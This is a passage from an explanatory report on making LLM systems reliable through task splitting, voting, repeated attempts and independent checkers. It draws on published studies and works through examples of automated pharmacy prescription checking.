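The case for a more capable model is strongest when the task requires open-ended judgement. For example, deciding whether a dose is safe for a patient who has liver disease and takes several other medicines requires weighing facts that no single reference entry combines. Giving the model source text still helps, as it did even for the best model in the meta-analysis study, and medical training may help a smaller model when good sources are missing.

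Checking the paracetamol prescription requires very little of this. A small model can extract the dose and frequency, and ordinary software can look up the maximum, calculate the daily total and compare the two. If the patient's record also mentions liver disease, the 4-gram limit may be too high, and the case should go to a pharmacist, perhaps with a larger model's summary of the relevant sources.

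## Can splitting a task into small voted steps replace a stronger model?

A builder can divide work much more finely than in the paracetamol check by giving a weak model one tiny step at a time and repeating each step until the answers agree. But more steps also mean more chances to fail, so success depends largely on how errors build up over a long task and how much it costs to remove them by voting.

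### How errors compound

The formula for repeated runs that must all succeed also applies to the steps of a task. If a model gets each of N independent steps right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^N. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

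The same formula implies that a model with single-step accuracy p has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that once single-step accuracy is high, a small gain in it can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes.

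Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. Some correct their mistakes, while others build on them and make things worse. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33%, but the model completed only 22%. The three strongest models in that study still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third. The formula is most useful as a baseline, and it fits most closely when each step starts fresh.

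### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER around that condition. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves.

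MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software puts into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so it stays short however long the task gets.

The software repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, an answer wins at 3–0 or 4–1 but not at 3–2. Before counting the votes, the software throws out any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It doesn't try to repair the format because Meyerson and colleagues found that long or garbled responses often came from confused reasoning. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

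To estimate how well this works, they assume that the right answer, with probability p, competes with a single wrong answer, with probability 1 − p. The lead then moves up or down by one with each vote until one side is k ahead. If p is above one half, the right answer wins with probability

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and a task of s steps succeeds with probability

P(task) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

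Solving for k gives the smallest lead that reaches a target probability t:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. If each call costs c, the whole task costs about

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

When the software discards some responses, the cost rises by a factor of 1/v, where v is the share it keeps.

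The required lead, k, grows very slowly with the length of the task. With 99.9% accuracy per step, a million steps need a lead of 3 votes, and a billion steps need 4.

Giving each call more than one step quickly becomes expensive because the responses must agree on every step in the batch. For a million steps at 99% accuracy per step, the formulas imply that batches of 100 steps roughly double the total cost and batches of 1,000 multiply it by about 17,000.

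### The exchange rate for a million steps

Without voting, a model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million steps to have a 95% chance of completing a million steps. The table uses the formulas above to show what is required with voting. The last column gives the price per call at which a model costs as much overall as the 99.9% model.

| Accuracy per step | k | Expected calls | Break-even price |
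|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 million | 100% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 million | 74% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 million | 30% |
| 80% | 13 | 22 million | 14% |
| 60% | 42 | 210 million | 1.4% |
| 51% | 420 | 21 billion | 0.014% |

The 90% model makes a hundred times as many errors as the 99.9% model but needs only about 3.3 times as many calls, so it is cheaper if each call costs less than about 30% as much. This comparison slightly favors the weaker model because k must be a whole number, and a k of 3 gives the 99.9% model an overall success rate of about 99.9%, well above the target. To match that, the 90% model would need a k of 10 and 12.5 million calls, and its break-even price would drop to 24% of the stronger model's.

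As a model's accuracy on each step falls toward 50%, extra votes become a much poorer substitute for a stronger model. At exactly 50%, the vote is a coin toss, whatever k is. Below 50%, raising k makes the result worse. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with a k of 3 and 4% of the time with a k of 8. In practice, wrong answers may differ from one another, and voting can then still favor a right answer that gets 40% of the votes, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer.

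Above the threshold, then, splitting and voting are a good substitute for a more capable model, at least if errors are independent.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves and used the cost formula to choose between models. Among the proprietary models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, was by far the cheapest for the whole task. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had made no errors, because the task needs a million calls. The open model gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but the service hosting it was less dependable.

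With gpt-4.1-mini and a k of 3, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A single run can't confirm the predicted 95% success rate, but the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, much as the formulas predict.

The formulas assume that every move is equally hard and that a second attempt is no more likely to fail where the first one did. In a preliminary test, gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 sampled moves twice and got none wrong both times. But at about one error per thousand moves, each run would contain only around ten errors, so the test could detect only a strong tendency to repeat errors. In the full run, which was more informative, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves if errors were independent. This happened on many more moves when the software accepted long responses and repaired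 badly formatted ones. Discarding such responses removed some of these repeated errors.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In two of the sample responses for this move, the model read a peg's disks in the wrong order, mistook the bottom disk for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. But it wrote down the resulting position differently each time, so the two responses counted as different answers. Comparing only the moves would have combined their votes.

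### What MAKER did not have to work out

The prompt told the model how to solve the puzzle, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The researchers also decided what counted as one step, and the software could test agreement by checking whether two answers were identical. Few real tasks come with a known method, defined steps and answers that can be compared this way. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes MAKER as executing a known plan and leaves planning to future work.

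Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to study execution over many steps, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve it without any model. This matters to builders because ordinary code can often do tasks that have a known strategy, a fixed set of steps and an exact test of agreement.

In a more general version, gpt-4.1-mini split the task itself and voted on how to split it. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit pairs right. This suggests a model can sometimes find the steps itself, although a calculator would again do better.

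### Steps that voting cannot fix

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same approach on a puzzle with far fewer moves. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row and have to change places by sliding and jumping. The prompt again included the strategy. The table shows how often the reasoning model o4-mini solved the puzzle with one move per call. The last column is for their own method, LEAD.

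| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | Voting, k = 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With voting, gpt-4.1-mini completed a million moves of one puzzle, but o4-mini, a reasoning model, could not complete 195 moves of another. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, so its average accuracy doesn't explain the failure. On a few moves, though, it was wrong more than half the time and tended to give the same wrong answer, so voting selected that answer.

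Copying the position was usually harder than choosing the move. When the model wrote out the new position, it would leave a letter out of a long row of identical letters for red checkers. When Pushkin and Abbé tested choosing and carrying out a move separately, with 32 votes each, accuracy on the whole step came close to accuracy on carrying out the move alone. Voting can bring a model up to what it can do on the hardest single operation but no further, a limit they call the "atomic competence barrier".

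A more capable model reaches the barrier at a larger problem size. Steps with an error rate above 50% first appeared at 12 checkers of each colour with o4-mini and at 15 with GPT-5.2. Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so a second model might correctly solve steps that the first gets wrong, which is one way to deal with correlated errors.

Splitting a task into the smallest possible steps can make a step hard. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only half the time when that move came first in the response, but every time when the response started two moves earlier. When several calls disagree about a move, LEAD therefore has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. It discards predictions that contradict the moves already made and votes on the rest. With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used nearly five times as many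 tokens as ordinary voting.

Pushkin and Abbé suggest a simpler remedy, numbering the checkers so that the model no longer has to copy a row of identical letters, but they did not test it. A builder who isn't testing the model's own abilities could also have the model choose the move and let software update the board. Either change would replace a step that voting cannot fix with an easier one, while keeping the same model.

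### What gets lost between calls

In MAKER, the position of the disks is all the information the next call needs. In most tasks, the necessary information is harder to pass on. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare the drawbacks of keeping a task whole and splitting it. A model that does the whole task in one conversation makes more errors as the conversation grows, which they call the attention tax. A model that starts afresh from a summary avoids this but may lack something the summary left out, which they call the handoff tax. Splitting helps when the attention tax it avoids is greater than the handoff tax it adds, so splitting alone would not help a model that worked equally well at any length.

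They tested this by having gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance over a list of transactions. Some transactions cancelled an earlier one and identified it only by a code, so the model had to find the amount in the conversation or in a note. In one long conversation, the error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% to 71% as the text grew. In the alternative, a new conversation began after every five transactions, starting from a note written in the previous one.

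Anchan and Sen measured the two taxes separately and predicted from the results that splitting would start to give more accurate answers at about 10 transactions. In tests with 20, 50 and 100 transactions, it did each time. With 20 transactions, the final balance was right for 64% of the lists with splitting and 49% without. With 100, it was right for 10% with splitting and for none without. Splitting helped, but it did not make the small model reliable.

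They estimated the handoff tax at 0.036, meaning each note multiplied the chance of success by e^(−0.036), or about 0.965. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true tax could be zero. If the estimate is right, the 19 notes in a list of 100 transactions alone would halve the chance of success. A 95% chance of success over a million handoffs would require a tax of no more than about 0.00000005 each, and voting within the steps could not make up for a larger one.

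A costly handoff also changes the best size for a step. If h is the handoff tax, g the amount of text that each step adds and λ the rate at which the attention tax grows with text, Anchan and Sen's model gives the best number of steps per call as roughly

√(2h / (λg))

For the transactions, this comes to about five. MAKER's formulas favour one step per call because they include voting and assume nothing is lost between calls.

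An experiment on value-added tax supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the same five subtasks, such as finding the right country and looking up the rate, among different numbers of model "workers". A single worker got 72% of cases right, five workers with one subtask each got 77%, and the two arrangements in between both got 83%. With only 40 cases, the lead of these two arrangements over five workers was not conclusive. Santos also inserted one false record in the correct format, which lowered accuracy in every arrangement, with the largest drops in those with the most workers.

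This kind of task resembles pharmacists' work because it combines classification, lookup and binding rules. An ordinary rule program produced the answer key. Once the facts of a case are in a structured form, that program can apply the rules without any of the models' errors.

### How much a strong model still adds

Splitting a task sometimes helps a strong model more than a weak one. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models tracked investors' transactions through long tables of prices. When an expert split the task among several model calls directed by ordinary software, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the older GPT-4o's went from 22.1 to 22.6. Splitting complemented capability here, probably because GPT-4o already failed too often on the short steps for removing the long context to help much.

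The opposite happened in *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026), where the surrounding program took over part of the task of turning written requests into edits to a three-dimensional scene. At first, each model had to work out which object the request meant, which operation to apply and what values to use. In the second version, the program worked out the object and the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and the model supplied the values.

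| | Half-billion-parameter model, before | After | Claude Fable 5.1, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All requests | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The small model nearly matched one of the strongest models available, without any training. Much of the gain came from a simpler format. Before the change, 51 of the model's 88 responses contained no usable operation, and afterward every response contained one.

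But the program also made errors that a better model could not correct. It chose the wrong operation for about three of the 22 requests that tested this choice, including some that Fable had handled correctly on its own. A builder who wants very few failures has to test such a program as carefully as the model it replaces.

Naming an unlabelled part still depended on the model. The program could find objects only because a person had labelled them, so some of the work had moved from the model to whoever prepared the scene. Gowda's test is good evidence that moving work into code can replace a great deal of scale, but it covers only one application. With only 9 to 22 requests for each kind of subtask, it is also weak evidence about rare errors.

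### Which pharmacy tasks split this way

MEDIC uses its model for only one step, marking the parts of a direction, and in principle that step suits voting well. Each part is short, the answer is normally in the text, and software can easily check whether two answers agree. Voting would not help MEDIC's current model, DistilBERT, because it always returns the same labels for the same text. It could help a general model whose answers vary between attempts.

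A single direction has too few parts for compounding to matter much, but a pharmacy processes many directions. Suppose 10,000 directions have six parts each, and a model gets each part right 99% of the time, except for 100 unusually worded parts, which it gets right only 40% of the time. With one attempt per part, it makes about 659 errors, 60 of them on the unusual parts. With voting and a k of 3, the ordinary errors almost disappear, but errors on the unusual parts rise to 77. Raising k to 8 would increase that to 96. Voting with a k of 3 still removes nearly nine-tenths of all errors, but almost all the remaining errors are on the unusual parts, where voting lowers accuracy.

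To remove these errors, the pharmacy has to change the step itself. Specialists could label more examples of the unusual wording, which is data curation. A more capable model might read it correctly, or a rule could send it to a technician. If one of these changes raised accuracy on the unusual parts from 40% to 90%, voting with a k of 3 would leave about 0.14 errors there instead of 77. A better model or better data therefore makes voting far more valuable when accuracy is near the 50% threshold.

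Checking a technician's typing against the prescription also splits well, since each part of the direction gives a separate yes-or-no comparison. Exact voting works poorly when a model writes the whole direction at once. "Take 1 tablet daily" and "take one tablet by mouth every day" may both be right, but the software would count them as different answers. Comparing the extracted parts is safer than having another model judge whether two directions mean the same, because that model might miss the difference between "once daily" and "once weekly".

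Splitting can't supply a missing fact either. If the direction is "500 mg before procedure" and the model isn't given the tablet's strength, a thousand votes will only show the most common guess at the number of tablets. If a prescriber writes "once daily" for methotrexate by mistake, every call that copies the direction correctly will return the same wrong frequency.

Tasks are hardest to split when their parts affect one another. If a prescription says to take four tablets a day for a week and then two a day, the schedule must include both doses in the right order. Separate model calls could interpret each phrase correctly and still produce the wrong schedule. For a patient who takes ten medicines, software can check all 45 pairs for known interactions. But if the patient has failing kidneys, the safety of the combination may depend on several medicines at once, which a call given only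 two of them cannot assess.

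## How far can repeated attempts and checkers reduce errors?

Voting until one answer leads by k votes works when a task splits into small steps and software can tell whether two answers match. A builder who can't split the task can still ask a model for several complete answers and keep one, or add a checker (a rule, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an answer). Either way, the builder spends more on each answer, hoping that a smaller model will be enough.

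### Small models with many attempts

Repeated attempts and checkers have a good record in mathematics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports that a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter one when a second trained model scored its answers. Snell, Lee and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) that a small model could beat one 14 times larger with the same total computation, on problems the small model already solved some of the time. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model beat one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems. The best search method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

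These studies compared existing models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked which model a developer should train when the model will attempt each question many times. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and k attempts take about 2Nk operations per token of output. A model a tenth of the size can therefore make ten times as many attempts with the same compute. The researchers added a term, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla law to represent error that shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and fitted the new law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

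The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares how well two models with the same training budget and the same answering budget predict the last word of a passage. The numbers of tokens and attempts follow from the cost formulas.

| | Small model | Model with the usual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
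| Training tokens | 115 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Attempts per question | 27 | 2 |
| At least one attempt right | 49.9% | 27.3% |

Small models trained this way scored highest on all eight tasks, and they still did after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training sets. But all the models were tiny by current standards, and on three of the tasks even the best score was below 2%. The larger problem is that in the last row of the table, Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the 27 attempts was right. A user who picks one of those attempts at random does no better than with a single attempt.

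### Picking the right attempt

For repeated attempts to reduce errors, at least one attempt has to be right and something has to select it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) separates these two requirements. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was right in 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right one 96% of the time (1 − 0.73^10). The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With many more attempts, at least one was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

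A model can also act as a judge and choose the best attempt. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this with a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. A generator learns a numerical rule from noisy examples and proposes k answers. The judge scores each answer by its distance from the judge's estimate, which may be inaccurate.

If the judge's estimate is close to the truth, the error keeps falling as k grows. If the estimate is far off, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that is close to the estimate but far from the truth. When selection is partly random, a judge whose estimate leans slightly in the opposite direction to the generator's bias does better than one whose estimate is exactly right.

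Halder and Pehlevan also worked out when extra attempts reduce error more than extra training data. When the judge is exact, the selection rule always takes the top-scoring answer, and training data is already plentiful, doubling the number of attempts cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the data barely changes it. This advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier. Even with an exact judge, it can disappear if the selection follows the judge's scores only loosely, and extra data then reduces error more than extra attempts.

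The tests on school mathematics broadly agree. With a general 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, results improved up to a certain number of attempts and then got worse. With a specialised judge that checked each step of the reasoning, the error fell almost steadily. The fourfold reduction doesn't apply to pharmacy instructions, because it measures how close a number is to the truth, and "once daily" isn't approximately right when the patient should take the drug once weekly.

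### A checker on 10,000 prescriptions

In high-reliability work, a checker usually has to decide whether to accept an answer at all. Suppose a model processes 10,000 prescriptions and gets 2% of them wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. It lets through 20 wrong answers and 9,310 right ones, so about 0.21% of the accepted answers are wrong.

This assumes the checker has a 90% chance of catching any error. Suppose instead that it cannot detect 30% of the errors, perhaps because it lacks a fact that the model also lacks. All 60 of those get through, along with a tenth of the other 140, for a total of 74. The table shows what a second checker would add if a prescription had to pass both.

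| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One checker without a blind spot | 20 | 9,310 | 0.21% |
| One checker with a 30% blind spot | 74 | 9,310 | 0.79% |
| The same, plus a second with the same blind spot | 61 | 8,845 | 0.69% |
| The same, plus an independent second checker | 7 | 8,845 | 0.08% |
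| Two independent checkers without blind spots | 2 | 8,845 | 0.02% |

A second checker with the same blind spot as the first catches only about 13 more errors while rejecting about 466 more right answers, or 37 for every error caught. If technicians type the rejected directions and get 2% of them wrong, they add nearly ten errors, which cancels most of the gain. The independent second checker rejects just as many right answers but catches 67 errors.

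Sending rejected prescriptions back to the model has a different effect. Iyengar gives the chance that a system ends up with a right answer after N attempts as

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. For the checker without a blind spot, a is 0.931 and s is 0.933. A second attempt raises the share of prescriptions with a right, accepted answer from 93.1% to 99.3%. But success can never exceed a/s, here 99.79%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 0.21%. Retrying therefore restores coverage without making the accepted answers any more reliable.

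The formula describes prescriptions that are all equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets the same 200 prescriptions wrong and the rest right, and that each new wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing the checker. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then rises from 0.21% after one attempt to 0.39% after two and 1.3% after ten, because each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

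### Weak models and incomplete tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same effect in programming. Models wrote code for problems that each came with a few tests. Those tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed whether the code was correct. In one problem, the code had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned fractions into whole numbers, but it passed the small set of tests because they contained only whole numbers.

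Among the solutions that passed the small set of tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several of the models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many times they tried. Retrying can't make a weak model as accurate as a strong one if the strong model's first attempts are right more often than the weak model's accepted answers.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored a right answer as 1, a wrong answer that passed as −c, and no answer as 0. With c set to 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though computation was free. With a high enough c it was zero. An accepted answer is worth having, on average, only if the share q of accepted answers that are right satisfies

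q > c/(1 + c)

which is 80% when c is 4. In the prescription example, the checker without a blind spot breaks even when one error does about 470 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The blind spot lowers that to about 125 times. If a wrong direction can kill a patient and a right one saves a technician some typing, neither checker is good enough to work alone.

Iyengar's later analysis supports the limit but adds a complication. On the same kind of programming problems, the small test sets passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model gives fewer wrong answers. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests passed every right answer, about 12% of the weak model's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong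 model's.

The strong model is still the better choice, but its remaining errors are harder to catch, so a pharmacy that switches to a more capable model should measure its checker's catch rate again. Iyengar found that resetting the passing score for each model removed the difference in catch rate for checkers that give a score instead of a verdict.

Whether a checker helps also depends on what happens after it rejects an answer. In a test of software agents, Iyengar found that checking a single attempt lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct work and the agent had no second attempt. A pharmacy can pass a rejected direction to a technician, so the system handles fewer directions automatically, but the technician may still reach the right answer. Checkers can reject correct work over trivial differences in wording. *Test-time Verification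 via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common scoring program for school mathematics that looks for the words "The answer is" and marks many correct answers wrong if they use a different phrase.

### How often models make the same mistake

The blind spot in the prescription example was an assumption, but several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those models came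 from different companies.

Kim and colleagues found that a model that judges other models overrates those weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrates models stronger than itself, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

The overlap also limits voting between models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the questions, such as references to a document the models didn't have.

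Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

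Human annotators amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes in Kohli's study, but the comparison with models favours them. The study treated the majority choice of 100 annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore not be errors.

Varying the judges doesn't eliminate the errors they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that they still shared errors despite differences in model family, prompt style or training. When Iyengar combined two models from different companies on the mathematics problems, the gain was 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their errors had been independent.

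Extra judges can still help on some tasks. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority vote accepted slightly more right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%). A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to pass. On difficult science questions, though, the majority of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the share of questions with a right final answer by 4.8 percentage points.

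The overlap also depends on the task, and it was low in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle. Builders have to measure it on their own application's errors, because they can't infer it from the number of models or of companies behind them.

### Checkers with their own information

A checker is most useful when it has information that the model lacked or failed to use. The table compares four kinds of checker on that basis, with examples from a pharmacy.

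| | Information it can add | Errors it may miss | Right answers it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug database | Usual schedules, maximum doses, available forms | A wrong dose within the normal range | An unusual dose that the prescriber intended |
| Program | Exact comparison and arithmetic | Cases that no rule or test covers | A correct direction in an unexpected format |
| Another model | Facts and skills that the first model didn't learn | Errors that both models make | Correct but unusual wording |
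| Person | The patient's history, or an answer from the prescriber | Mistakes that look routine | Cases the person can't confirm in time |

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct. Their majority verdict was right 82.4% of the time, while running the code on a fifth of the available tests gave the right verdict 87.6% of the time. One problem asked for the number of n-digit integers that start or end with 1. The code used a correct formula, but four of the seven models rejected it, one of them because it made a mistake in its own derivation. Running the code, which doesn't require following the derivation, gave the right verdict.

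Shu also combined the panel and the program. When the panel split four to three, the program's verdict replaced one of the four majority votes. This raised the panel's accuracy to 85.6%, still below that of the program alone. A builder with a reliable outside check should therefore be careful about letting models outvote it. However, the comparison favours the program, because its tests were a subset of those that defined the right verdict, so it could miss a fault but never reject correct code.

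More computation can't always make up for missing information. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a model-based checker that looks for errors in smaller and smaller parts of a solution. The checker rejected more wrong solutions as it examined smaller parts, but the improvement then levelled off.

For example, if a prescriber mistakenly writes "once daily" for methotrexate, a second model that compares the copy with the prescription will find no difference. If the pharmacy asks that model whether the schedule is sensible, the model has to rely on its training, which may have left the same gap as the first model's. A program that compares the frequency with a database entry doesn't depend on what either model has learned.

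An independent check can be valuable even if it catches few errors. In the prescription example, the second checker with the shared blind spot caught 90% of the errors it could detect and brought the error rate down to 0.69%. An independent check that rejected the same share of right answers would reach the same error rate by catching 17% of the errors that the first checker missed.

Checkers also reduce coverage, the share of cases a system can handle. Doctors prescribe methotrexate on other schedules for some cancers, so a rule that stops every daily dose would also stop correct prescriptions. A pharmacy can let some of these through by adding the diagnosis to the rule, but if the diagnosis isn't in the record, someone has to call the prescriber. MEDIC's guardrails similarly left about a fifth of cases without a suggestion.

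The database check can also miss a wrong dose that is within the normal range. If the prescriber writes 15 mg once weekly and the model returns 10 mg once weekly, the check may pass it. Comparing the output with the original prescription catches this error but misses the prescriber's mistake of writing "once daily". A pharmacy that runs both checks can catch both errors without a second language model.

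## Do stronger models make application design unnecessary?

Voting, checkers and database rules take work to build and maintain. If next year's model will hardly need them, a pharmacy might do better to wait for that model.

### General methods against engineered systems

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that use more computation eventually work best by far. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and programs based on search and learning overtook theirs as computation got cheaper. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on massive search.

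By this argument, a general model will eventually outperform a pharmacy's handwritten rules for reading prescriptions. But search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, and a system that generates many answers and tests them is doing a kind of search, so the argument also supports parts of application design. Sutton also wants AI agents to discover facts for themselves rather than have people build them in. That is less attractive in a pharmacy, where people already know a drug's maximum dose and nobody should find it by trial and error.

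In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued for systems that combine model calls with other components, partly because of cost. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget raises this to 35%, while generating and testing many solutions raises it to 80%. They also argue that a model's knowledge is fixed once training ends, that a model trained on all of a company's files can't be relied on to show each user only the permitted ones, and that training can almost never guarantee that a model avoids a certain behaviour. A better model could overturn the cost argument, but it still wouldn't contain information that changed after training, such as yesterday's update to a patient's record.

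A third position is that agents should use small models for most jobs and call large ones sparingly. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that agents mostly call a model for narrow, repetitive jobs with a fixed output format, and that a small fine-tuned model can do most of these. By "small" they mean a model that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. This position depends on application design, because someone has to divide the work into narrow jobs. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default, but reserves some cases for large ones, including safety-critical judgement.

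### How o1-preview overtook Medprompt

Medical exams are one example of a model overtaking an elaborate design. In 2023, Microsoft researchers built Medprompt, a procedure for getting better answers from GPT-4 without training it further. Software searched a database for solved questions similar to the new one and put them in the prompt, along with explanations GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then reasoned step by step. The software repeated this several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the majority answer.

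A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the same exam questions with a plain prompt. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five examples in the prompt | 81.4% | About 237 |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2% | About 125 |
| o1-preview, plain prompt | 96.0% | About 51 |

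Medprompt removed nearly half of GPT-4's errors, and o1-preview made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4 with Medprompt. Memorised questions can't explain the whole lead, because o1-preview also scored 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 with Medprompt.

Majority voting, one part of Medprompt, still improved o1-preview's results on every test, though at a high cost. But adding five examples to the prompt made the model significantly worse, and OpenAI advised against telling it to think step by step because training had already taught it to. On one smaller test of clinical knowledge, GPT-4 with Medprompt still outscored o1-preview, 95.8% to 93.6%.

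Reinforcement learning had thus trained the model to do some of what application design had done before. Each exam question contains all the available information about the patient, and the answer doesn't depend on current records or on who is asking. Medprompt could therefore improve only reasoning and recall, which better training also improves.

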